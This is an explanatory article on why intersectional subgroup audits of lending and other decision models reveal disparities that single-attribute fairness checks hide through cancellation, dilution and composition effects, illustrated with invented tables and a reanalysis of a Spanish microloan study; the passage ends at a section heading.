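# Why intersectional subgroup audits reveal disparities that single-attribute fairness checks average away

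## What a fairness check compares

An intersectional subgroup audit tests whether a decision system treats people who share two or more personal characteristics, such as young married borrowers or Black women, worse than others. It belongs to the field of algorithmic fairness, which studies how automated decisions about loans, jobs or bail affect different groups. The usual check in that field is simpler. An auditor divides people by one characteristic and compares how often each group receives favourable or incorrect decisions.

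A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic that raises concern about unequal treatment, whether or not the law protects it. Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023) use the term this broadly in *Fair Models in Credit*, a study of small loans in Spain. Their list includes sex, age and marital status, but also two attributes that fairness research rarely examines, single parenthood and number of children. They withheld all of these from the model that scored the borrowers. A fairness check is still needed in such a case because other data, such as a postcode, can stand in for the missing attribute.

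Comparing groups by one sensitive attribute and ignoring all others is a single-attribute check.

### Three rates from one table

Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or reject applicants, and 2,000 people apply. The counts below are invented. "Young" means under 25.

| Group | Would repay | Approved among these | Would default | Approved among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 250 | 190 | 150 | 57 |
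| Older | 1,000 | 800 | 600 | 240 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The model approves 190 + 57 = 247 of the 400 young applicants, or 61.8%, and 1,040 of the 1,600 older ones, or 65%.

The *true positive rate* is the share of people who merit the favourable decision (here, those who would repay) who receive it. It is 190/250 = 76% for the young and 800/1,000 = 80% for the older group. So the model wrongly turns away 24% of creditworthy young people and 20% of older ones.

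The *false positive rate* is the share of people who receive the favourable decision among those who do not merit it, here those who would default. It is 57/150 = 38% for the young and 240/600 = 40% for the older group.

The table shows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, which no real lender knows. A lender observes repayment only for people who got a loan, and Kim and colleagues point out that those people are probably not representative of everyone who applied. True and false positive rates in studies of lending therefore usually describe only past borrowers.

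### Three families of criteria

Fairness researchers have proposed more than twenty measures for comparing groups, and most fall into three families. In the formulas, $A$ is the sensitive attribute, with values $a$ and $b$; $\hat{Y}=1$ means the model approves; and $Y=1$ means the person would repay.

Independence requires equal selection rates, and it reflects the interest of anyone who wants a loan, whatever their prospects of repaying it:

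$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Separation requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and it reflects the interest of the people whom the model judges, above all the creditworthy applicant who fears a wrongful refusal:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y=1 \text{ and } y=0$$

Sufficiency requires that a given decision carry the same chance of repayment in every group, and it reflects the interest of the lender, who wants an approval to mean the same risk whoever holds it. For approvals the formula is:

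$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=b)$$

In the invented table, 190 of the 247 approved young people would repay, as would 800 of the 1,040 approved older people. Both rates are 76.9%, so approvals in the two groups are equally safe for the lender, although the other two criteria fail by a few percentage points.

The choice between the families depends on where one thinks group differences come from. Independence suits someone who thinks that groups are alike underneath and that any difference in the records results from past unfairness. Separation and sufficiency use recorded repayment as the benchmark, without adjusting for past unfairness. A model that predicted every repayment correctly would satisfy both, but if 70% of one group and 60% of another would repay, it would approve the groups at those different rates and so violate independence.

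Nor can a useful model satisfy all three when groups differ in how many people would repay. Say that two groups have the same selection rate, 65%, and the same share of repayers among the approved, 76.9%. Then people who are both approved and creditworthy make up 50% of each group. If 62.5% of one group would repay, its true positive rate is 50/62.5 = 80%. If only 55% of the other would, its rate is 50/55 = 91%, and separation fails. (In the invented table 62.5% of both groups would repay, which keeps this complication out of the way.)

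Kim and colleagues chose separation for their study of combined attributes because it accounts for both kinds of error. A wrongful refusal deprives the applicant of a loan, while a wrongful approval can hurt both the lender and the applicant, who ends up with a debt they cannot pay.

### The average odds difference

Separation involves two gaps, and auditors often want one number. The average odds difference is the mean of the gap in true positive rate and the gap in false positive rate, each taken as the rate of the group thought to be at a disadvantage (the "unprivileged" group, $u$) minus the rate of the comparison group (the "privileged" group, $p$):

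$$\text{AOD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\text{TPR}_u - \text{TPR}_p) + (\text{FPR}_u - \text{FPR}_p)\right]$$

*Fair Models in Credit* misprints the formula, applying the half to only one of the gaps. For the invented lender, with the young as the unprivileged group, the two gaps are −0.04 and −0.02, so the average odds difference is −0.03. A negative value means the model approves the young less often than older people with the same repayment behaviour.

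Kim and colleagues write that a value of zero indicates equal odds. That holds in one direction only. Equal rates always give zero, but so do unequal rates whose gaps have opposite signs. Change the model so that it approves 175 of the 250 young people who would repay and 75 of the 150 who would default, and leave the older group alone. The young now have a true positive rate of 70% against 80%, and a false positive rate of 50% against 40%:

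$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.70-0.80)+(0.50-0.40)\right] = 0$$

This model is worse at telling which young borrowers will repay. It refuses 25 more young people who would have repaid, and lends to 15 more who will default, than it would at the older group's rates. Both are harms, but the average odds difference is zero because the extra loans to defaulters count as a benefit to the young and offset the extra refusals. Averaging the absolute gaps gives 0.10 instead. Reporting the two gaps separately is even safer.

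### How large a gap counts

Real models almost never give two groups exactly equal rates, so a check needs a tolerance. Kim and colleagues treat a model as fair if the difference between groups lies between −0.10 and +0.10. They took this band from earlier research on loan data, and the choice of 0.10 is a convention rather than a mathematical result. They apply the band to selection rates, the average odds difference and the share of approved applicants who repay. The invented lender, in its original form, passes all three checks, with values of about −0.03, −0.03 and 0.

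The other common tolerance comes from US employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, and other federal agencies jointly adopted guidelines on hiring and promotion. Under the codified text, EEOC (2024), a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate will generally count as evidence of "adverse impact". The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) describes this four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb, not a legal definition, and gives an example. If an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants, the last three rates are 85%, 80% and 75% of the white rate, so only the American Indian rate falls below four-fifths.

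A rule based on ratios and a band based on differences can give conflicting results. Selection rates of 10% and 5% differ by only 0.05, which is inside the band, but their ratio is one half, which fails the four-fifths rule. Rates of 90% and 75% pass the rule with a ratio of 83%, even though they differ by 0.15. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In the agencies' example, an arrest-record screen disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The selection rates are therefore 90% and 96%, and their ratio of 94% passes the rule, but the Hispanic rejection rate is two and a half times the white rate. The agencies said they would still find adverse impact there, because the difference was both statistically reliable and large enough to matter. They also make an exception to finding adverse impact when a large difference rests on very few people.

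The rule covers employment, not lending, though fairness researchers cite it for many kinds of decisions. Its legal standing is now in doubt. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion dated 9 June, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional as written because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The guidelines were still in effect on that date. In July the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to issue a final rescission in November, effective in January 2027. The commission has since sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

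### Splitting the table again

An intersectional subgroup is a group of people who share particular values of two or more sensitive attributes. The table below shows the same 2,000 applicants and decisions as the first table, divided by marital status as well as age.

| Subgroup | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among those who would default | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
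|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, married | 25 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 38.8% | 50% | 20% |
| Young, unmarried | 165 of 200 | 51 of 120 | 67.5% | 82.5% | 42.5% |
| Older, married | 200 of 250 | 60 of 150 | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Older, unmarried | 600 of 750 | 180 of 450 | 65% | 80% | 40% |

The model rejects half of the young married applicants who would have repaid. The average odds difference between young and older married applicants is −0.25, far outside the band, and the selection rate for young married applicants is 57% of the highest subgroup's rate, far below four-fifths. Yet the model passes the check by age and would also pass a check by marital status alone. The selection rate is 60.6% for married applicants and 65.5% for unmarried applicants, a ratio of 93%, and the average odds difference is about −0.05.

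The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the word "intersectionality" in 1989. She was writing about US courts that judged Black women's discrimination claims by the experience of Black men or of white women, and so missed discrimination specific to Black women.

The agencies behind the four-fifths rule considered such subgroups and decided not to require comparisons between them. According to the EEOC document of 1979, an employer compares men with women, and racial and ethnic groups with one another, but has "no obligation to make comparisons for subgroups" such as Black women. The agencies reasoned that a neutral and objective procedure with no adverse impact on any race, sex or ethnic group is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. The invented lender shows that such an impact is possible, but the document contains no data on how often it occurs. The agencies did add that the apparent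 exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination.

None of the three criteria needs new mathematics for subgroups. Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, replace the single value $a$ with a combination of values $s$, for example $s$ = (young, married). Independence then becomes

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s') \quad \text{for all combinations } s, s'$$

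and the other criteria change in the same way.

The number of groups to compare does grow with each added attribute. With $n$ attributes of two values each, there are $2^n$ full combinations, or 4 for two attributes, 8 for three, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. The number grows faster when attributes have more values. Kim and colleagues sorted borrowers into two sexes, two age bands, three classes by number of children, two by single parenthood and three by marital status, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 full combinations, though some are empty by definition (a single parent has at least one child). They kept the task manageable by combining only two attributes at a time.

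An auditor may also care about partial combinations, such as all young married people regardless of sex. Each two-valued attribute can then take either value or be left open, which gives $3^n - 1$ groups, excluding the group of everybody. That is 8 groups for two attributes and 59,048 for ten, but the number of people stays the same. Kim and colleagues had records on 129,457 borrowers. An even spread over the 1,024 full combinations of ten attributes would put about 126 borrowers in each. Real populations are spread unevenly, so many combinations would have too few people for a reliable rate.

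## How averaging over a group hides a gap

The invented lender passed its check by age while turning away half of the creditworthy young married applicants. The reason is arithmetic. A group's rate is the average of its subgroups' rates, and each subgroup's weight is its share of the group. If an attribute $B$ divides the people with $A=a$ into subgroups, then

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = \sum_b P(B=b \mid A=a)\, P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, B=b)$$

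The identity also holds for the true positive rate if we count only people who would repay, and for the false positive rate if we count only people who would default. Of the 250 young applicants who would repay, 50 are married and 200 are not, so the true positive rate for young applicants is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 82.5% = 76%.

A subgroup's weight in a group average depends on which rate is being checked. Young married people make up 20% of young applicants but only 13% (31 of 247) of the young people the model approves, so they count for less in a check on how many approved borrowers repay than in a check on selection rates. A subgroup that the model rejects more often has less effect on any figure calculated only from approved applicants.

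An average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) uses this fact to prove a one-way guarantee that if no subgroup's rate exceeds another's by more than a given ratio, the same limit holds between groups defined by fewer attributes. A group's rate lies between those of its worst-treated and best-treated subgroups, so the gap between two groups cannot be wider than the widest gap between subgroups. The guarantee applies to the subgroups' actual rates, so it may not hold for an audit that skips or discounts tiny subgroups. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) gives an example in which sparse subgroups count as fairly treated even though a single attribute shows a disparity of 0.4.

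There is no such guarantee in the other direction, because very different subgroup rates can have the same average. Suppose two groups contain the same share $s$ of people with $B=1$. Let $g_1$ be the gap between the groups among people with $B=1$, and $g_0$ the gap among people with $B=0$. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

$$\text{gap between the groups} = s\,g_1 + (1-s)\,g_0$$

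A single-attribute check measures only the left-hand side, which can be small because $g_1$ and $g_0$ have opposite signs or because a large $g_1$ has a small weight.

### Cancellation

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the extreme case of gaps with opposite signs. In it, race and gender have two values each, the four combinations are equally common, and a classifier accepts only Black men and white women.

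| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The acceptance rate for Black men is 100 percentage points higher than for white men, and the rate for Black women is 100 points lower than for white women. Each gap has a weight of one half, so they average to zero in the check by race. The check by gender also gives zero. Comparing true and false positive rates misses the disparity too. If half the people in every subgroup merit acceptance, both rates are 50% for men, women, Black people and white people, but zero for Black women.

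Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering* and note that it can be intentional or inadvertent. Milder versions are easy to construct. In *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025), 90 of 100 people in one subgroup (90%) get a certain result, as do 180 of 240 in another (75%). The combined rate is 270 of 340, or 79%, and every row and column of the table has that same rate.

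Exact cancellation requires a special pattern. When the four subgroups are equally large, both single-attribute gaps are zero only if subgroups that differ in both race and gender have equal rates. Black women can then do badly only if white men do just as badly. The toy example is therefore a poor model of the usual worry, that one intersectional subgroup fares worse than all the others, and dilution is a better one.

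### Dilution

Suppose only one subgroup has a gap, so that $g_1 = d$ and $g_0 = 0$. The group's gap is then $s \times d$. With a tolerance of 0.10, a check passes whenever $d$ is at most $0.10/s$. The subgroup's gap can therefore be as large as 0.20 if the subgroup makes up half of its group, and 0.40 if it makes up a quarter. If it makes up a tenth, the check passes whatever the size of the gap.

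Every intersectional subgroup belongs to several groups, though, so a disparity stays hidden only if the check on each attribute misses it. Suppose that 10% of applicants are Black, that half of every racial group are women, and that a lender approves 50% of Black women and 70% of everybody else. Black women are a tenth of all women, so the check by gender shows a gap of only 0.02. But they are half of all Black applicants, so the check by race shows a gap of 0.10, which is right at the limit. The size of the gap that both checks can miss therefore depends on the larger of these two shares.

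The invented lender example shows both dilution and a little cancellation. Among married applicants who would repay, the true positive rate is 0.30 lower for young people than for older people. Among unmarried applicants who would repay, it is 0.025 higher for young people. Weighting the married gap by 0.2 and the unmarried gap by 0.8 gives −0.06 + 0.02 = −0.04, which is the gap found in the check by age.

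### Composition effects

So far the two groups had the same mix of the second attribute, or the mix made no difference. (The older applicants were somewhat more often married than the young, but the lender treated married and unmarried older people alike.) When the mixes differ, another term appears. Let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the shares of people with $B=1$ in groups $a$ and $b$, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the rates of the two subgroups of $b$. Then

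$$\text{gap} = s_a g_1 + (1-s_a) g_0 + (s_a - s_b)(r_1 - r_0)$$

The last term is the composition effect. It can hide a gap that runs through every subgroup. Suppose a lender approves parents less often than childless people, and married people more often than unmarried ones:

| Approved | Married | Unmarried | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 195 of 300 (65%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 245 of 400 (61.25%) |
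| Childless | 80 of 100 (80%) | 195 of 300 (65%) | 275 of 400 (68.75%) |
| All | 275 of 400 (68.75%) | 245 of 400 (61.25%) | 520 of 800 (65%) |

Parents are 0.15 behind childless people with the same marital status, and unmarried people are 0.15 behind married people with the same parental status. But three quarters of the parents are married, compared with one quarter of the childless people. This difference raises the parents' average by 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 relative to the childless average, which halves their measured gap to 0.075. The gap by marital status is also 0.075, so both checks pass, even though unmarried parents are 0.30 behind married people without children.

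When the same effect is stronger, it reverses the direction of a gap. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship between two variables changes direction when the population is split into groups. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists two related paradoxes. In Yule's association paradox, two variables are associated in the whole population but not in any of its parts. In the amalgamation paradox, the association is stronger or weaker in the whole population than in every part, as it is for the parents above.

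Foulds and colleagues give an example of a full reversal, with numbers that they adapted from a well-known comparison of kidney stone treatments and relabelled as university admissions:

| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B |
|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, because most applicants of gender A belong to race 2, which the university admits less often. The gaps within the races contribute +4.8 percentage points to the overall gap and the difference in racial composition contributes −9.4, which leaves −4.6. An auditor who checked gender alone would find a gap within the tolerance and think it favoured gender B. The guarantee of Foulds and colleagues still holds despite this reversal,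 because the widest ratio between subgroups is 4.5 (rejection rates of 31.3% and 6.9%), compared with 1.26 for gender alone and 2.4 for race alone.

If both groups have the same mix of subgroups, the composition term is zero and a reversal cannot happen. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) makes this point in general form. So an auditor who sees a gap shrink, grow or flip after splitting the groups can compare their mixes to find out why.

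Differences in the makeup of groups can also produce an overall gap that the subgroups do not have. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) retells the standard example, graduate admission to Berkeley in the fall of 1973. The university accepted 44% of men and 35% of women, but the pattern did not seem to hold within departments, because men and women had applied to different ones. The admission rates alone do not determine which comparison is fair. Foulds and colleagues would compare within departments if the choice of department is a legitimate reason for different outcomes. Few people would consider a second sensitive attribute, such as race, a legitimate reason.

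### Plain addition

A subgroup can also fare badly without cancellation, dilution or different mixes. Suppose two independent attributes each have two equally common values, one of which puts people at a disadvantage. A lender approves 70% of people with neither disadvantage, and each disadvantage lowers the approval rate by 8 percentage points. The lender therefore approves 62% of people with one disadvantage and 54% of people with both.

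A check on the first attribute compares the average of 62% and 54%, which is 58%, with the average of 70% and 62%, which is 66%. The gap of 0.08 is within the tolerance, and the check on the other attribute gives the same result. Yet people with both disadvantages are 0.16 behind people with neither. Each check measured its gap correctly, but the tolerance applies to each attribute separately, while the gaps add up for people with both. With five such attributes, people with all five disadvantages would be 0.40 behind people with none, and all five checks would still pass.

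This assumes the attributes are independent. If people with one disadvantage were more likely to have the other, each check would pick up part of both gaps and show more than 0.08. The opposite happened with the parents above. Most of them were married, which was an advantage, so the checks showed less than the full gap.

### Interaction

It is tempting to conclude from a hidden gap that a system treats a combination of attributes in some special way. The test for this is whether the two attributes interact. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, written mainly for epidemiologists, start from a difference of differences. Let $p_{11}$ be the rate for people with both attributes, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ the rates for people with only one of them, and $p_{00}$ the rate for people with neither. The interaction is

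$$(p_{11} - p_{01}) - (p_{10} - p_{00}) = p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00}$$

The first bracket is the effect of the first attribute on people who have the second attribute, and the other bracket is its effect on people who don't. If the two effects are equal, the interaction is zero and the combined disadvantage is the sum of the two separate ones.

| Example | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Interaction |
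|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and female, in the example of Kearns and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Black and female, with a gap for Black women only | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Unmarried and a parent | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Two independent gaps of 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0 |

All four examples pass both single-attribute checks at a tolerance of 0.10, but only two involve any interaction. The size of the subgroup's gap doesn't show whether there is interaction either. Unmarried parents are 0.30 behind with no interaction, which is further than Black women, whose 0.20 gap comes entirely from interaction.

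The difference affects the remedy. In the example with two gaps of 0.08, a lender that removed both gaps for everyone they affect would also remove the 0.16 gap. In the example from Kearns and colleagues, both single-attribute gaps are already zero, so there is nothing to fix at that level.

Health researchers use the same arithmetic under other names. *Intersectional equity in health care*, a study of northern Sweden, takes highly educated men as its reference group. The "joint disparity" is the difference between them and women with little education. It is the sum of the disparities for gender alone and education alone, plus an "excess intersectional disparity", which is the interaction. With older unmarried applicants as the reference group, the invented lender's young married applicants have a joint disparity of −0.30 in true positive rate. Youth alone contributes +0.025 and marriage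 alone contributes nothing, so the excess is −0.325. Subgroup differences can also be large with little excess. According to *Understanding unequal ageing*, emerging research finds big health differences between intersectional subgroups, and these are mostly additive.

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. On the ratio scale, there is no interaction if $p_{11}p_{00}/(p_{10}p_{01})$ equals 1. For the two gaps of 0.08 it is (0.54 × 0.70)/(0.62 × 0.62) = 0.98, so there is a slight interaction in ratios and none in differences. VanderWeele and Knol use lung cancer data to show how much the results on the two scales can differ. The risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither tobacco smoke nor asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. In differences, the combination adds 3 percentage points beyond the separate effects. In ratios, it multiplies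 the risk by less than the product of the separate effects (the measure is 0.78). If both attributes have an effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales, so saying that two attributes interact means little without naming the scale. VanderWeele and Knol recommend examining both scales, but regard differences as more relevant to public health because they translate into numbers of people, an argument that also applies to loans.

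### When single-attribute fairness does limit subgroup unfairness

Single-attribute gaps alone don't usefully limit how large subgroup gaps can be. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) makes this point about true positive rates when cautioning that its own results cover only one attribute at a time. Setting a limit requires some information about how the attributes relate to each other and to the decisions.

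Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, measure the gap between two groups as the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio of their rates. Equal rates give 0, and a rate three times another gives log 3, or about 1.10. The widest gap between any two subgroups is $u^*$, and the widest gap between any two groups defined by attribute $k$ alone is $u_k^*$.

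Their simplest result concerns one outcome, say approval, and needs two assumptions: the attributes are independent in the whole population, and they are also independent among the people who are approved. Under these assumptions Bayes' rule breaks a subgroup's selection rate into one factor per attribute:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a_1, \dots, a_d) = P(\hat{Y}=1) \prod_{k=1}^{d} \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a_k)}{P(\hat{Y}=1)}$$

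The best-treated subgroup has the best value of every attribute and the worst-treated has the worst value of every attribute, so the ratios multiply and their logarithms add:

$$u^* = \sum_{k=1}^{d} u_k^*$$

Suppose a lender approves 40% of applicants, and for each of two evenly split attributes the rates are 44% and 36%. Each attribute passes both common tolerances, with a difference of 0.08 and a ratio of 82%. If the assumptions hold, the subgroup with both advantages has a rate of 0.40 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 48.4%, and the subgroup with both disadvantages has a rate of 0.40 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 32.4%. The difference is now 0.16 and the ratio 67%, and both fail. Under the same assumptions, no subgroup can have a rate below 32.4%, so the auditor can work out the worst case from the two single-attribute checks without counting anyone in a subgroup.

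Single-attribute checks can miss subgroup gaps even when the attributes are independent in the population. In Kearns and colleagues' example, race and gender are independent in the population, but among those accepted, a person's gender can be inferred from their race. Molina and Loiseau give a milder counterexample, with four equally large subgroups and rates of 25%, 75%, 75% and 25%. Every single-attribute gap is zero, but $u^*$ is log 3.

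They also state a version that covers all outcomes at once, which requires the attributes to be independent among the rejected too. This is extremely strict for a yes/no decision. Two attributes that are independent among the approved and among the rejected can be independent in the whole population only if at least one of them is equally common in both groups, so at most one attribute can show any gap when all these conditions hold. Molina and Loiseau write that their conditions are almost never satisfied by chance.

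So they also prove a bound that needs no such assumption. Draw a decision at random, then draw two subgroups, each in proportion to its numbers among the people who received that decision, and call the gap between their rates $U$. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of such draws satisfy

$$U \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}\, s^*}{\sqrt{\delta}} + \max_y \sum_{k=1}^{d} u_k(y)$$

where $u_k(y)$ is the widest single-attribute gap in the rate of outcome $y$. The quantity $s^*$ measures the departure from independence. It combines two standard deviations, one describing how unevenly the true frequency of each combination departs from the frequency that independence would imply, and the other describing the same thing among people with the same decision. It is zero exactly when the attributes are independent in both senses. An auditor can estimate it from the whole sample without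 having many people in every subgroup.

The bound covers only most pairs, and it is loose. In the counterexample with rates of 25% and 75%, $s^*$ is about 0.48 and the single-attribute gaps are zero. With $\delta = 0.1$ the bound is about 4.3, so in at least 90% of draws one rate is no more than about 70 times the other. The largest ratio is actually 3. A second bound in the paper, which also uses the fact that no rate exceeds 1, lowers the limit on the ratio from about 70 to about 15.

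Molina and Loiseau trained a model to predict poverty from about 2.5 million records of the 1990 US census, and compared subgroup gaps with single-attribute gaps for 12 sets of eight attributes. They describe the bounds as "not very effective". Adding up the single-attribute gaps, which carries no guarantee, came reasonably close to the true subgroup gap on average. It failed on artificial data with ten attributes and randomly generated subgroup rates. Each value of an attribute then averages over 512 subgroups, so the random differences cancel and the sum of the single-attribute gaps is close to zero regardless of the gaps between subgroups.

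A counterexample proves that a system can pass every single-attribute check and still be severely unfair to a subgroup, and a bound limits how severe that unfairness can be under stated conditions. Neither shows how often this happens, which depends on the subgroup rates that real systems produce. Single-attribute checks would be nearly useless if those rates were random, but would give a fair idea of the worst case if disadvantages mostly added up. Kearns and colleagues report that standard learning methods produced violations like the one in their toy example on real datasets. But Molina and Loiseau summarise later experiments by the same group in which subgroup and single-attribute unfairness were sometimes uncorrelated, sometimes correlated and sometimes equal, depending on the model and the data.

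## Evidence from loan records on age, marital status and children

Most loan records contain few sensitive attributes, but the Spanish records that Kim and colleagues studied contain five. They cover 129,457 people who took out loans of up to €700 from an online lender between 2013 and 2019. About 65% of these borrowers repaid.

The study came out as a preprint in August 2023 and seems to have no journal version. *Double-edged sword of AI & big data* (Kim, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, appears to describe the same work.

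### The model and its test

Kim and colleagues audited the decisions of a model they trained to predict repayment, counting each prediction of repayment as an approval. They did not audit the lender's own decisions, because everyone in the dataset had received a loan. Their results describe what such a model would do if a lender used it, and are not evidence that this lender treated anyone unfairly.

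The researchers started with 3,123 features of each borrower. Most came from bank transactions, and others came from a credit bureau or described the borrower's device, such as its browser and screen resolution. They dropped features that closely tracked others and used a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to pick the 30 most useful features in each big category, which left 376. The original list includes income per person, which presumably depends on household size and so could partly stand in for the family attributes the model was not given.

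The model was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It was trained on 70% of the loans, reduced to equal numbers of repayers and defaulters, and tested on the remaining 38,837 loans. Its accuracy was 70%, while approving everyone would have given 65%. Together with the published F1 score of 0.79, which combines the true positive rate with the share of approved borrowers who repay, this implies that the model approves about 86% of repayers and 59% of defaulters.

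Kim and colleagues recalculated each fairness figure on 500 random resamples of the data and published the average of the results, without a range. As before, a gap between −0.10 and +0.10 passes.

### Seven gaps that pass and six that fail

These are the average odds differences for one attribute at a time:

| Group | Compared with | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 0.009 |
| Under 25 | 25 and over | 0.006 |
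| 1–2 children | No children | −0.004 |
| 3 or more children | No children | −0.031 |
| Single parents | Everyone else | −0.026 |
| Single | Married | −0.044 |
| Divorced | Married | −0.066 |

All seven pass, and so do the matching gaps in selection rate and in the share of approved borrowers who repay. This holds only for the full model. Kim and colleagues also trained a version without the bank transactions and device data, which is closer to a traditional credit score. In that version, the gap between divorced and married borrowers widened to −0.109, which a check of marital status alone would have caught.

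They then compared the same groups within subgroups of a second attribute, such as young with older borrowers among married people only. The published table has 40 such comparisons, and six of them fail:

| Comparison | Gap | Borrowers in the worse-off subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Young vs older, among married people | −0.151 | 583 |
| 3+ children vs none, among the young | −0.144 | 36 |
| 1–2 children vs none, among the young | −0.140 | 1,431 |
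| 3+ children vs none, among single people | −0.123 | 836 |
| Young vs older, among people with 1–2 children | −0.121 | 1,431 |
| Single parents vs others, among the young | −0.121 | 1,168 |

The six failures are not separate findings. Five of them concern young people who are married or have children, a group of at most 2,050 people, or 1.6% of all borrowers in the data. Young single parents make up 80% of young people with children, so the last row largely repeats the third.

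The ten comparisons of women with men showed nothing similar. The largest gap is −0.042, among people with three or more children. The table does not split the marital status gaps, which are the largest single-attribute gaps.

### Why the check by age passed

Kim and colleagues' appendix gives the number of repayers and defaulters in every subgroup. These counts are enough to trace how the large gaps disappear from the overall figures, although the paper does not do so. Unless noted otherwise, the remaining calculations on the Spanish data are not in the paper.

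The check by age dilutes the gap for young married borrowers because they make up only 583 of the 16,610 young borrowers, or 3.5%. Their share is 2.9% among young people who repaid and 4.6% among those who defaulted, so their gap of −0.151 lowers the overall figure for the young by only about 0.006. Even if the model had refused all of them, the check by age would have shown a gap of about −0.01.

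Young parents are a larger group, and here some cancellation comes in too. The published gaps fix the position of every subgroup relative to older people without children. (The two possible routes to each figure for young parents agree to within 0.001.)

| | No children | 1–2 children | 3+ children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | +0.023 | −0.117 | −0.121 |
| Older | 0 | +0.005 | −0.026 |

Averaging these positions, with each subgroup weighted by its size, should give back the published single-attribute gaps. An exact calculation would need the true and false positive rates separately. As an approximation, one can weight each subgroup by the mean of its share of the repayers and its share of the defaulters. The result is 0.009 for age, where the paper has 0.006. For one or two children it is −0.004 and for three or more it is −0.031, both the same as in the paper's table. (The paper's text gives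 −0.081 for three or more children, which must be a slip.)

The check by age shows little difference between young and older people because 91% of the young have no children, and this group does slightly better than older people without children. That advantage contributes about +0.021 to the check. Young parents have a much larger disadvantage, but they are only 9% of the young, so it contributes about −0.011.

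The table also shows that neither young people without children nor older people with one or two children are at a disadvantage in the model. Kim and colleagues write that being young and having children compounded each other, but that wording suggests two disadvantages adding up, which the model doesn't show. The interaction is −0.117 − 0.023 − 0.005 = −0.145, which is larger than the whole gap. Among young married people it is larger still, at −0.174, if single people are the reference. If this disadvantage counts as discrimination, it is intersectional in the sense that the separate effects don't explain it.

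### Children help married borrowers and hurt single ones

The check by number of children gives almost zero for one or two children, and most of the borrowers behind that figure are over 25. Cancellation is the main reason. Having one or two children goes with more approvals among married people and fewer among single people:

| | Repaid, no children | Repaid, 1–2 children | Gap in the model's approvals |
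|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 65% | 59% | −0.065 |
| Married | 62% | 68% | +0.076 |
| Divorced | 62% | 65% | +0.020 |

These three gaps are within the tolerance, so an auditor who looked only for failures would miss the pattern. Single parents and married parents still face quite different odds, and the average is not accurate for either group.

The three gaps average +0.016 when weighted by the marital status of people with one or two children. A composition effect of about −0.016 offsets this, so the total is roughly zero, compared with the published −0.004. The composition effect arises because most people with one or two children are married or divorced, while most people without children are single, and among people without children the model appears to approve the married and divorced less often than the single.

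The model's approvals follow the differences in repayment shown in the first two columns. Married parents repaid more often than married people without children, while single parents repaid less often than other single people. Among married borrowers, 52% of the young repaid, compared with 66% of the older ones. Among young borrowers, 52% of those with one or two children repaid, compared with 65% of those without any. The model has no rules based on age or family, but its rules separate the same groups using bank records and other features.

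### How many people the gaps rest on

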